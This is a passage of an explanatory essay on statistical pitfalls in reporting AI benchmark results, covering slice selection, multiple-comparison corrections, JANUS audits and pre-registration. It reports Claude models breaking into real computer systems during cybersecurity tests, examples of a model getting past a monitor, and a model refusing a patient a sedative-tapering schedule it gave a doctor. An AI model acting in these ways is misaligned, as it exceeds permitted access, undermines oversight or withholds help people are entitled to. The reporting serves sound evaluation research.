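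A full table also helps readers judge how large the differences are. Suppose every subject has 100 questions, both models score about 70%, and their marks have the typical correlation of 0.5. The difference on each subject then has a standard error of 4.6 points. A reader can divide each subject's difference by its standard error and calculate the standard deviation of the 57 results. It will be about 1 if the models are equal on every subject, and about 1.5 if the true differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance typically moves these figures by about 0.1, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. With the 20 small slices in the earlier example, the analyst could barely make this distinction. Using the shrinkage formula, a reader would keep about half of each observed difference if the figure is 1.5, and almost none of it if the figure is 1. A reader who sees only the winning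 subject can't tell how much to shrink its difference.

Saying which subjects differ takes stronger evidence. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, and about three of the 57 will miss the truth. To be 95% confident that all 57 intervals contain the truth, the evaluator can use a Bonferroni correction. The intervals then have to extend

$$z_{1-0.05/(2 \times 57)} \approx 3.33$$

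standard errors each way. The table gives the lead that A needs over B, in percentage points.

| Questions in the subject | Lead needed if the reader chose the subject in advance | Lead needed if the reader picked it from the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 15.2 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| 1,500 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

With the wider intervals, more real differences go undetected. If A's true lead on a subject with 100 questions is 10 points, the ordinary test detects it 59% of the time and the corrected test 13% of the time. Making the corrected intervals as narrow as the ordinary ones would take nearly three times as many questions.

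Readers who chose their slice before seeing the results don't need the correction. A law firm that would have looked up professional law whatever the table showed can treat a 3-point lead there as significant. A journalist who scans all 57 rows and stops at professional law because the gap looks large can't draw that conclusion from the same lead. A full table therefore lets readers with different needs each use their own pre-specified slice, which they can't do if an evaluator publishes only a few highlights.

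### What readers do with the table

Publishing the other 56 rows doesn't change the largest gap. With 100 questions per subject, the largest gap between two equal models would average about 12 points either way. Readers with the full table can discount it, but many people will see it in a headline or a social media post, without the table. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it published results for all three parts of τ2-bench, but the main text discussed only the part on which GPT-5 led by 38.5 points.

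A did lead by 12 points on those 100 questions, but the headline will probably be the broader claim that A is better at virology.

Someone who doubts the headline can test it again, which is cheap for a simple benchmark. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a shared repository of more than 200,000 evaluation results and estimate that reproducing all the runs behind them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which works out at a few dollars per result. They expect the total to be orders of magnitude higher once tests of AI agents, repeated runs and human marking are included. The estimate also covers only the existing questions. If the doubt is about the questions themselves, someone who knows virology has to write and check new ones.

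### Who chose the rows?

A complete table can also hide a real difference. Suppose model A is 8 points better than model B on questions that need a calculation and 8 points worse on questions that need a memorised fact, and half the questions in every subject are of each kind. The two models will have the same expected score in all 57 subjects, so the subject table doesn't show the difference. Across MMLU's 14,000 or so questions, the gap on calculation is about 15 standard errors, so anyone who sorted the questions by kind would easily find it.

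Something similar may happen on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies factor analysis, which finds groups of items that the same models tend to get right. The four groupings that best explained the differences between models seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning, such as calculation in several steps or recall of specialist facts, rather than school subjects, so two physics questions could belong to very different groupings. The labels for these groupings are tentative, because GPT-5 suggested them after reading 100 items for each grouping and the researchers then revised them by hand. Still, a table of scores by subject may average away much of the difference between models.

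The same paper found a stranger grouping in bAbI Task 15, an older test of simple deduction. An item might state which animals are afraid of which, say that Emily is a wolf, and ask what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into groups according to the right answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. A model's score therefore depends partly on which animal it tends to name, not only on whether it can reason. Evaluators would be unlikely to give each animal its own row in a results table.

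Evaluators can also hide a weak slice by merging it with a stronger one. In the invented benchmark, the model got 10 of 40 Swahili items right. If the table combines those items with 160 others on which the model scores 75%, the resulting "other languages" row will show 65%. The table then covers every item and the total is correct, but readers can't see that the model scored 25% on Swahili.

An evaluator who reports every row of a table may still have chosen which table to publish. For example, they might divide the same questions by subject, length, difficulty, format and year, then publish only the table with the most impressive row. Even if the intervals in that table are wide enough to account for all its rows, they don't account for the four unpublished tables, so the chance of reporting a false difference between two equal models can rise from 5% to as much as 25%.

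### What happened before anyone made the table?

A table that reports every slice still covers only the runs that went into it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

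The July list included every incident the search had found, so nobody had picked out the flattering ones. It still missed one incident, and readers couldn't have known this from the list. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That makes the count of four much more credible, though the initial scan would have missed an incident that left none of those signs.

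A table that reports every slice can still contain errors from running or marking the tests. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project that publishes detailed evaluation results, and compared the marks item by item. On one reasoning benchmark, a model called Pythia had scored zero because its official answers were blank. Someone who saw only the scores would have taken this for a lack of ability, but in the rerun Pythia gave real answers and got a few right. On another benchmark, the official run and the rerun followed the same procedure but used different items, because a software change had altered the order of the data.

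Sometimes the error affects the whole table. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. That 15-point gap is about as large as the lead A would need to stand out on one of the 100-question subjects after correcting for all 57. A full breakdown of either score by subject wouldn't have shown that anything was wrong.

### How complete are published results?

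Batzner and colleagues' repository gives a rough idea of how completely evaluation results are reported. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from leaderboards, papers and testing software in 31 formats. They measured how often each field was filled in, giving every format equal weight.

| Detail | How often it is available |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Which measure the score uses | 77% |
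| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Where the model ran | 27% |
| Temperature (how random the model's answers are) | 23% |

Without the number of samples, a reader often can't calculate even the simplest standard error. Reporting could also be less complete than the table suggests. Batzner and colleagues found that only about 2% of individual results included where the model ran, compared with 27% of formats in the table. The larger sources evidently leave this out more often, and the same could be true of sample sizes. But the collection isn't a random sample of evaluations, and some sources may have recorded details that they didn't export. The figures also don't show how often developers' own release documents include error bars.

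Results for each item are optional in this repository. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that they should be the default, and describes a second repository, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Coverage is uneven, ranging from 11 to 252 models per dataset. The paper also points out that an evaluator needs each item's mark to calculate the average, so publishing the marks takes some conversion and checking but no new runs.

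Detailed data lets outsiders test choices that the evaluator didn't think to vary. METR calculates a model's time horizon using how long each task takes people, averaged over those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also counted the people who failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the time it takes for the horizon to double, which matters most for forecasts, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data needed to check this.

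Regulators have also started to rely on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several places where the EU's AI Act does so, including its accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and its rules for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Under Annex XI of the Act, developers of models that pose a systemic risk must document their evaluation methods and results in detail. They have to give this documentation to regulators who ask for it but don't have to publish it, so regulators may be able to check a slice that the public can't.

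### When is there a good reason to withhold results?

Publishing every question can ruin a benchmark, because developers may train on it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 old programming-contest problems and none of 10 recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. They propose that evaluators keep the questions secret and publish the design, meaning what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. Colleges' entrance exams in the United States work this way. (Secrecy is harder to keep with AI models, because an evaluator has to send every question to the developer's own servers to test a commercial model.)

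An evaluator could keep the questions secret and still publish results for each one, identifying it by number and listing its topic, length and format, along with every model's mark on it. Readers could then calculate standard errors for any slice that those labels define, or rearrange the table. But they couldn't read the questions to create new categories or find errors in the answer key. The evaluator could make both possible by releasing the questions after a new version of the test has replaced them.

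Safety evidence can be sensitive for other reasons, and a company may withhold the evidence that would change a reader's mind. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report concluding that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards.

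The omission may have been for security rather than to look good. People might copy an example of a model getting past a monitor, but the example is also evidence that the monitor is weak. If a company withholds every such example, even for security reasons, the resulting selection bias will make its monitoring look better than it is.

Readers also can't work out how large the effect could be, because they don't know how many examples are missing or how serious those examples are. They could do this for the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified.

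An outside reviewer can at least say whether the missing material matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The most useful evidence about how much AI speeds up research is likely to be that kind of information, so readers can't treat what remains as a fair sample. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can largely judge that report by its published evidence, but have to take more of the October assessment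 on trust.

METR's independence was limited too, because Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They describe the review as fairly lightweight, and they saw only the internal report, not the data behind it. If Anthropic had also left a failure out of that report, the reviewers would have had no way to notice.

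### Which disclosure fixes which problem?

Evaluators can disclose several different things, and each deals with a different way of being misled.

| What the evaluator publishes | What readers can do with it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Every row of one table | Count the rows, and discount the most striking one | Whether the evaluator rejected other tables |
| Every item, answer and mark | Divide the items in other ways, and find marking errors | Whether some runs are missing |
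| Every run, including dropped ones, with the reason | Recalculate the score under a different rule | Whether the reason is correct |
| A dated record of the analysis | See whether the claim came before the results, and how many slices the analyst computed | Which other slices the analyst would have been willing to report |

None of these removes a hidden difference in the mix of items, such as one slice being mostly multiple choice. Publishing each item's format lets a reader correct for that difference, but only if the reader suspects that format affects the scores.

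The order of the analysis is easy to leave out, because a finished table looks the same whether the analyst chose a slice before or after seeing the results. An evaluator who claims that A beats B by 3 points at professional law is in the law firm's position if they chose that subject before seeing the results, and in the journalist's if they chose it afterwards. A dated plan can show which happened. Without one, a reader should use the stricter threshold of 3.9 points, or a higher one if the evaluator may have tried other tables too.

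Publishing every item also recreates the original problem, because anyone can now search the results for a striking slice, including the developer's rivals and people looking for a good story. If a hundred people explore the data and only the three who find something striking write about it, nobody knows how many comparisons were made, even though the evaluator hid nothing. But other readers have the same data, so they can check whether the striking result holds when the slice is defined slightly differently, and whether equally reasonable slices show the opposite.

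## Which methods make a slice found after the fact credible?

An analyst who has found a striking slice can check it in two ways. They can work out how striking the best slice from the same search would be by chance alone, and they can test the slice on questions the search didn't use. Repantis and colleagues combined both checks in a procedure called JANUS and measured how often it goes wrong, which makes it a useful example.

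### How JANUS works

Before looking at the errors, the auditor writes a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether the question is long. They divide the questions into a discovery set for the search and a holdout set for checking what the search finds. For each property $g$, they calculate the gap in error rates on the discovery set:

$$\text{gap}(g) = \text{error rate with } g - \text{error rate without } g$$

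Some gaps will be large by luck. To find out how large a gap luck can produce, the auditor shuffles a property's yes and no labels among the questions and leaves the errors where they are. If 30 of 80 questions had the property, 30 still have it after the shuffle, but which 30 is random. Repantis and colleagues call the shuffled property a decoy, and any gap it shows is due to chance.

The auditor makes 100 or 200 decoys and uses them to set a threshold $\tau$ for the size of the gap:

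$$\text{estimated false share} = \frac{L \times D(\tau)/K}{R(\tau)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of real properties, and $R(\tau)$ is how many of them have a gap of at least $\tau$. $K$ is the number of decoys, and $D(\tau)$ is how many of them pass. The top line estimates how many real properties would pass by luck. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated false share at 10% or less. For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, JANUS can accept six properties if at most 12 decoys pass, because 10 × 12/200 is 0.6, which is 10% of six.

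The auditor then recalculates the gap for each surviving property on the holdout set. JANUS counts a property as confirmed if the gap has the same direction and is still at least 10 percentage points.

### What did JANUS find?

Repantis and colleagues wrote 160 questions that each asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed three. The model answered 102 correctly. The list had five properties and five combinations of them, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten.

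| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Gap in discovery | Gap in holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, distracting rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, distracting rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
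| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six properties involve a long chain, so they are closer to one finding than to five. In several errors, the model stopped partway along the chain and returned an intermediate key.

The researchers had made the long chains harder on purpose, so this mainly shows that JANUS can find a very large planted pattern. They also tried two public benchmarks where nobody knew beforehand what patterns, if any, existed. MuSiQue asks questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 asks about long documents. They tested 7 properties on 150 MuSiQue questions and 41 on 115 LongBench v2 questions, and none got past the discovery stage.

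SliceLine, the slice-finding program mentioned earlier, found many slices in the same results, including groups on LongBench v2 with error rates of 85% to 93%, against 51% overall. One condition that defined the 93% group was a low density of names and similar phrases. In a separate analysis of 34 properties, questions with a high density of these phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery set. The p-value was 0.008, but if all 34 properties were irrelevant and independent, at least one would do that well about a quarter of the time. On the holdout set, the gap was 5 points.

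The property may still be relevant. The holdout set had 58 questions, which probably put the standard error of the gap at 13 points or more, so a true gap of 20 points would be compatible with what Repantis and colleagues saw.

### How much does JANUS miss?

Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. To measure it, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the increase.

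| Audit | True gap of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled (160 questions) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue (150) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS would miss a real 15-point weakness at least nine times in ten, so a weakness it doesn't confirm may still be real. A developer would be wrong to cite the two empty results as evidence that the model has no weak spots.

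More questions would help, but only for gaps well above the 10-point minimum. Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout questions needed:

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{(\delta - c)^2}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{\pi} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the true gap, $c$ is the minimum gap of 0.10, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the error rates with and without the property, and $\pi$ is the share of questions that have it. For an 80% chance of passing, $z$ is 0.84. If half the questions have the property and the error rates are 55% and 40%, the auditor needs about 280 holdout questions, and the property must also pass the discovery stage. A true gap of exactly 10 points will pass the holdout check only about half the time, no matter how many questions there are.

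JANUS also raises more false alarms than the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that no property had any real link to them. With the LongBench v2 properties, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of the shuffles, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. In the other two audits, the rates were 3.3% for JANUS and 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg, and 2.6% and 1.6%.

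The small number of decoys explains most of this. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a lone property passes the discovery stage if its gap is larger than every decoy's. When everything is noise, the largest of the 141 gaps belongs to a real property about 41/141, or 29%, of the time. The simulation gave 23%, partly because the properties overlap. Using 1,000 decoys cut the rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%. Even then, JANUS does not guarantee that the share of false findings stays below 10%.

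A single confirmed pattern from a small audit could easily be a fluke. In simulations with the LongBench v2 settings, JANUS confirmed something false 8.5% of the time and a true 15-point gap 3.8% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two simulations used different kinds of property.

### Corrections for a fixed list of slices

Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over repeated studies. The analyst calculates a p-value for each of $m$ slices and sorts them from smallest to largest. They find the largest $k$ for which

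$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and report the first $k$ slices, where $q$ is the false discovery rate they will accept.

The contract-law slice, with 26 right answers out of 30, has a p-value of about 0.03. If that is the lowest p-value among 20 slices and $q$ is 10%, the slice fails, because it needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. But if seven of the 20 slices, including contract law, had p-values of 0.035 or less, all seven would pass. Whether a slice passes depends on the other slices' p-values, so an analyst could help a weak slice pass by adding several slices already known to be different.

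Something like this may have happened in the controlled audit. An uncorrected test at the 5% level selected four properties, but Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected six. Because six of the ten properties passed, the p-value threshold rose to 0.06, which included two properties with p-values just above 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% selected only two properties.

The usual proof that Benjamini–Hochberg works requires the tests to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence. Slices overlap, so their tests may not meet this requirement. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, proved that the method still works in large samples for overlapping groups if each answer is either right or wrong and the analyst compares each group with a level known in advance. A comparison of two models doesn't meet these conditions, because the difference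 between their marks on an item can be −1, 0 or 1. Cherian and Candès expect the method to work anyway.

The shuffled-maximum test is stricter. The analyst shuffles the right and wrong marks among the questions, recalculates the gap for every slice and records only the largest. After thousands of shuffles, they report a slice if its gap in the original data is larger than 95% of these maximums. Each shuffle applies to all the slices, so the test accounts for their overlap instead of treating the 242 related filters as independent. In the controlled audit, it selected three properties.

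Shuffling the marks among questions assumes that every question was equally likely to receive any of them. That fails if groups of questions share a passage, but the analyst could then shuffle whole groups. The version Repantis and colleagues used compares raw gaps, so the smallest slices, which are the noisiest, tend to set the threshold for all the others.

If software chose the slices by a fixed rule, the analyst can rerun the whole search on each shuffled set of marks, as in the earlier check on AI agents.

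### Bounds for every subgroup at once

An analyst who wants reassurance that no slice is bad needs a guarantee that covers every slice at once. Cherian and Candès calculate a bound on the model's performance for each subgroup, with, say, 95% confidence that all the bounds are correct. A reader can then rely on the bound for any of these subgroups, even one they picked for its score.

One method uses the bootstrap, which simulates new data by drawing examples at random from the old data, with some appearing more than once. For each simulated dataset, the software recalculates every subgroup's score, scales the errors so that tiny groups don't dominate, and records the largest one. After several hundred repetitions, it uses the 95th percentile of these largest errors to widen every subgroup's bound.

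In one example, prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. A check of 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input showed, with 95% confidence, that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1.

Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag possible problems, but simultaneous bounds to certify that a group is fine, because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg to data on 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The procedure flagged nearly every group of under-25s as having a false-positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

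The bounds need many independent examples. In one simulation, bounds meant to be correct 90% of the time were correct 84% of the time with 100 examples and 88% with 1,600. When the model's error in a range was truly below a chosen limit, the bounds could establish this only 15% of the time with 100 examples, compared with 74% with 1,600. Slices of most benchmarks have closer to 100 examples than 1,600.

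### What if nobody wrote a list?

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can declare any result significant, but someone exploring results on a dashboard doesn't know how many slices they will look at. One crude solution is to halve the threshold with every test, but by the tenth test the analyst would need a p-value below 0.00005.

Zhao and colleagues built their charting software around alpha-investing, which gives the analyst a limited budget for testing. Each test uses some of the budget and each discovery adds some back, so an analyst who keeps finding real patterns can keep testing. Opening more charts never changes earlier decisions about which results are significant. The software counts every filtered chart as a test unless the user says otherwise.

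The guarantee covers a slightly different measure from the ordinary false discovery rate, and Zhao and colleagues assume that the tests are independent. That assumption may be reasonable for a series of unrelated questions, but not when someone keeps splitting the same slice. Each new slice then comes from items already selected for their good results, so its p-value is too small even before the budget is applied.

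A holdout set avoids these problems because the analyst can search the discovery set however they like. *VizRec* (De Stefani, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes three drawbacks. Nothing the analyst sees during the search counts as a finding until the holdout set has confirmed it. Each step has less data. If the analyst checks several slices on the holdout set, they also need to correct for that.

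Splitting the data to check a slice can greatly reduce statistical power. Zhao and colleagues give an example where a test on 500 records from each of two groups has 99% power, but only 76% if the analyst splits the data in half and requires a significant result in both halves. Benchmark slices are usually much smaller. Splitting a topic with 25 items leaves 12 or 13 for the check, and a score on so few items has a standard error of about 13 points.

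Repeatedly using the same holdout set gradually makes it part of the search. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout that slows this down by revealing as little as possible about the holdout data. The analyst submits a result from the discovery data. If the holdout data roughly agree, the software confirms only that. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst can check an enormous number of results this way, as long as few of them fail.

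This method's guarantees are weak at the size of most benchmarks. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), Rogers, Srebro and colleagues found that methods of this kind beat using a fresh piece of the data for each question only when both the dataset and the number of questions are large. For a related method that adds noise to every answer, their improved formula guarantees an accuracy of about ±40 points on 20 questions about averages over 1,000 items. Splitting the items into 20 sets of 50 and using each set once gives about ±26 points by a similarly cautious formula.

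These are worst-case figures for an analyst who is trying to break the system. Rogers and colleagues therefore propose "Guess and Check", in which the analyst uses any method to guess an answer and its error bar, and the guess is then checked against the holdout set. Each wrong guess widens later error bars, but correct guesses have little effect on them.

### Correcting the winner's score

The methods so far mostly decide which slices to believe. An analyst may also want to know how good the winning slice really is.

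Inference conditional on selection estimates the winning slice's true accuracy from its score, given that it was chosen for scoring highest. Suppose the best of 20 topics scored 88% on 25 items, and the runner-up scored 72%. With the earlier standard error of 9.2 points, the corrected 95% interval starts at about 64%, not far below the ordinary interval's 70%. If the runner-up scored 84%, the corrected interval starts at about 9%, because a score that barely won is weak evidence of the topic's true accuracy. The method also requires the analyst to state the exact rule that picked the winner, so it can't correct for a choice made because a slice "looked interesting".

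Like the earlier shrinkage formula, multilevel models pull every slice's score towards the average and depend on the assumed spread of the true scores. They can also share information between related slices, such as all the questions in one language. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) says that such estimates don't support the same statistical conclusions as a confidence interval.

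Another option is to split the data repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues' version, SIREN, reports a model's score after someone has tuned its prompt. It starts from a frozen shortlist of prompts and a new set of questions. SIREN uses half the questions to weight the prompts and the other half to score them, repeats this with ten different splits, and averages the results.

SIREN was tested with 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro. Picking the best prompt and reporting its score on the same questions gave a result 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference score on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of the reference score.

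The comparison is biased toward SIREN because the reference follows SIREN's own weighting rule. With the settings Zhang and colleagues used, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the result is close to an unweighted average of the shortlist. Much of the 1.0 to 3.1 point gap is therefore the difference between the best prompt and a typical one. Zhang and colleagues also tried picking a single winner on part of the questions and scoring it on the rest, over repeated splits. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the winner was picked and scored on the same questions, and this gap is a better guide to how much of the winner's score was luck.

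Repeated splitting shows how much a finding about a slice depends on one lucky division of the data. Repantis and colleagues repeated their audit with 200 different splits. JANUS confirmed the long-chain property in all 200, but the property about rows near the end in only 144. It confirmed nothing in 197 splits for MuSiQue and 194 for LongBench v2. Repantis and colleagues warn that this measures sensitivity to the split and isn't independent confirmation, since every split reuses the same answers. If the original questions happened to suit the model, all 200 splits could lead to the same wrong conclusion.

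### New questions

The simplest remedy is to write new questions for the slice and report the score on those alone. That score needs no correction for the number of filters the analyst tried, even if the analyst has forgotten the search or was dishonest about it.

Testing the finding may take many new questions. Suppose the analyst wants an 80% chance of showing that the model scores above its usual 70% on contract law, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true rate is 87%, fewer than 40 new questions are enough. But earlier calculations suggested that the best estimate is nearer 74%, and detecting that would take about 790. If the analyst trusts the 87% and writes 37 questions, they have about a 12% chance of detecting a true rate of 74%. They would probably miss the difference because the test was too small, and wrongly conclude that the finding was false.

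Writing 790 good contract-law questions takes lawyers a lot of work, but writing as many maths problems with answers that a computer can check may take an afternoon.

The new questions also have to stay out of the model's training data. If they come from the same source as the old ones, they won't reveal a hidden difference in format, as in the earlier example of questions containing a number.

### Writing the plan down first

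Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. It turns a slice found in old results into a pre-specified slice for new ones. Several AI evaluations did this in 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, prompts and scoring scripts before generating any data, and barred edits to the locked file even to fix a flaw. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, fixed 13 expected outcomes after exploring one part of its data, then tested them once on the other part. Nine came out exactly as expected, and readers would have had no way to tell those nine from the other four before that test.

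Following a registered plan is harder than writing one. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) registered a plan to test six models on 60 medical scenarios in which too much caution could harm someone. In 22 pairs of scenarios, a patient and a doctor ask about much the same problem. For example, one model refused to give a patient a schedule for coming off a sedative but gave one to a doctor. On a scale from 0 to 4 for harm from omissions, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors, averaged over five models.

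The paper lists many departures from its plan in a table. The plan excluded data from pilot runs, but 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis came from a pilot. It called for detailed scoring of all 3,600 responses in the main run, but only 245 received it. Gringras added a system prompt and didn't run a planned check of the main scorer against physicians. The plan also didn't include the combined test behind the 0.38 figure. It had a separate test for each model, and three of the five were significant.

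The direction of the result still seems fairly solid, though its size is less certain. A different AI judge, which scored every response, found a gap of 0.22, with 18 of the 22 pairs pointing the same way. Apart from some controls, Gringras had also kept only scenarios that triggered models' caution during the pilots, so neither figure applies to medical questions in general, as the paper acknowledges. Readers can see all this because the plan and the departures from it are public. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) went further and registered a rule that any recorded deviation would downgrade every claim to "descriptive only", then applied it when a deviation occurred.

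Pre-registration has a special weakness in AI. Anyone can run an existing model in private, see the answer and then register a "prediction", whereas a medical researcher can't secretly run a trial before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering the analysis for the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can have tried it on that model beforehand.

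Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written peer reviews among 100 from 2020, all presumed to be human-written. In the other, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings and counted a false effect if the result reached 3% on the first task or 53% on the second. The effect failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the calories. They then registered their own experiment, and six of the seven false effects on the last model before registration disappeared on the next one, Grok 4.20.

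The calorie result is weaker evidence about prompts than it seems. With 100 items, a result can easily reach 53% by chance. Of the 184 valid results in their table, 44 (24%) reached that level. A combination that had just produced a false effect produced another 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other combination. Most of these effects were probably noise that a rerun would also have removed. The wait for a new model is short, though, averaging about two weeks across the four companies they followed.

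Confirming a slice requires new questions, not just a new model. Suppose a model scores 87% on a topic instead of 70% only because the topic's 25 questions happened to be easy. Many of the same questions will be easy for the next model. If that model is equally good overall and its marks have the typical correlation of 0.5 with the old model's, it will score about 79% on the topic. About half of the 17-point gain that came from luck would reappear, and the analyst would mistake it for confirmation.

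### Which method suits which search?

These methods all guard against gaps found by chance in a search through many slices. They don't correct the bias from filtering on the model's own output, such as keeping only the runs in which it didn't mention a test. Such a filter can change the mix of scenarios, and a gap that comes from the mix will replicate on every holdout set.

| How the slice came about | Suitable method | Main weakness |
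|---|---|---|
| The analyst chose it before seeing results | Ordinary confidence interval | Needs a dated plan that the analyst followed |
| It stood out in a fixed list | Benjamini–Hochberg, or the shuffled-maximum test if one false claim would be costly | Misses moderate differences in small slices |
| Software found it by a fixed rule | Rerun the whole search on shuffled marks | Fails if related questions aren't shuffled together |
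| Someone found it by clicking through a dashboard | New questions, or an untouched holdout set | Needs many items |
| It came from a series of separate questions | Alpha-investing | Breaks down when each slice comes from the last |
| It supports a claim that no slice is bad | Simultaneous bounds | Very wide for small slices |
| The analyst wants its true score | Multilevel model, or new questions | The model depends on its assumptions |
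| It has a different mix of items from the rest | Reweighting, or new questions with a matched mix | Corrects only for properties that someone recorded |
| It contains runs picked by what the model said or did | None of the above; run an experiment | The result may not apply to other models or scenarios |
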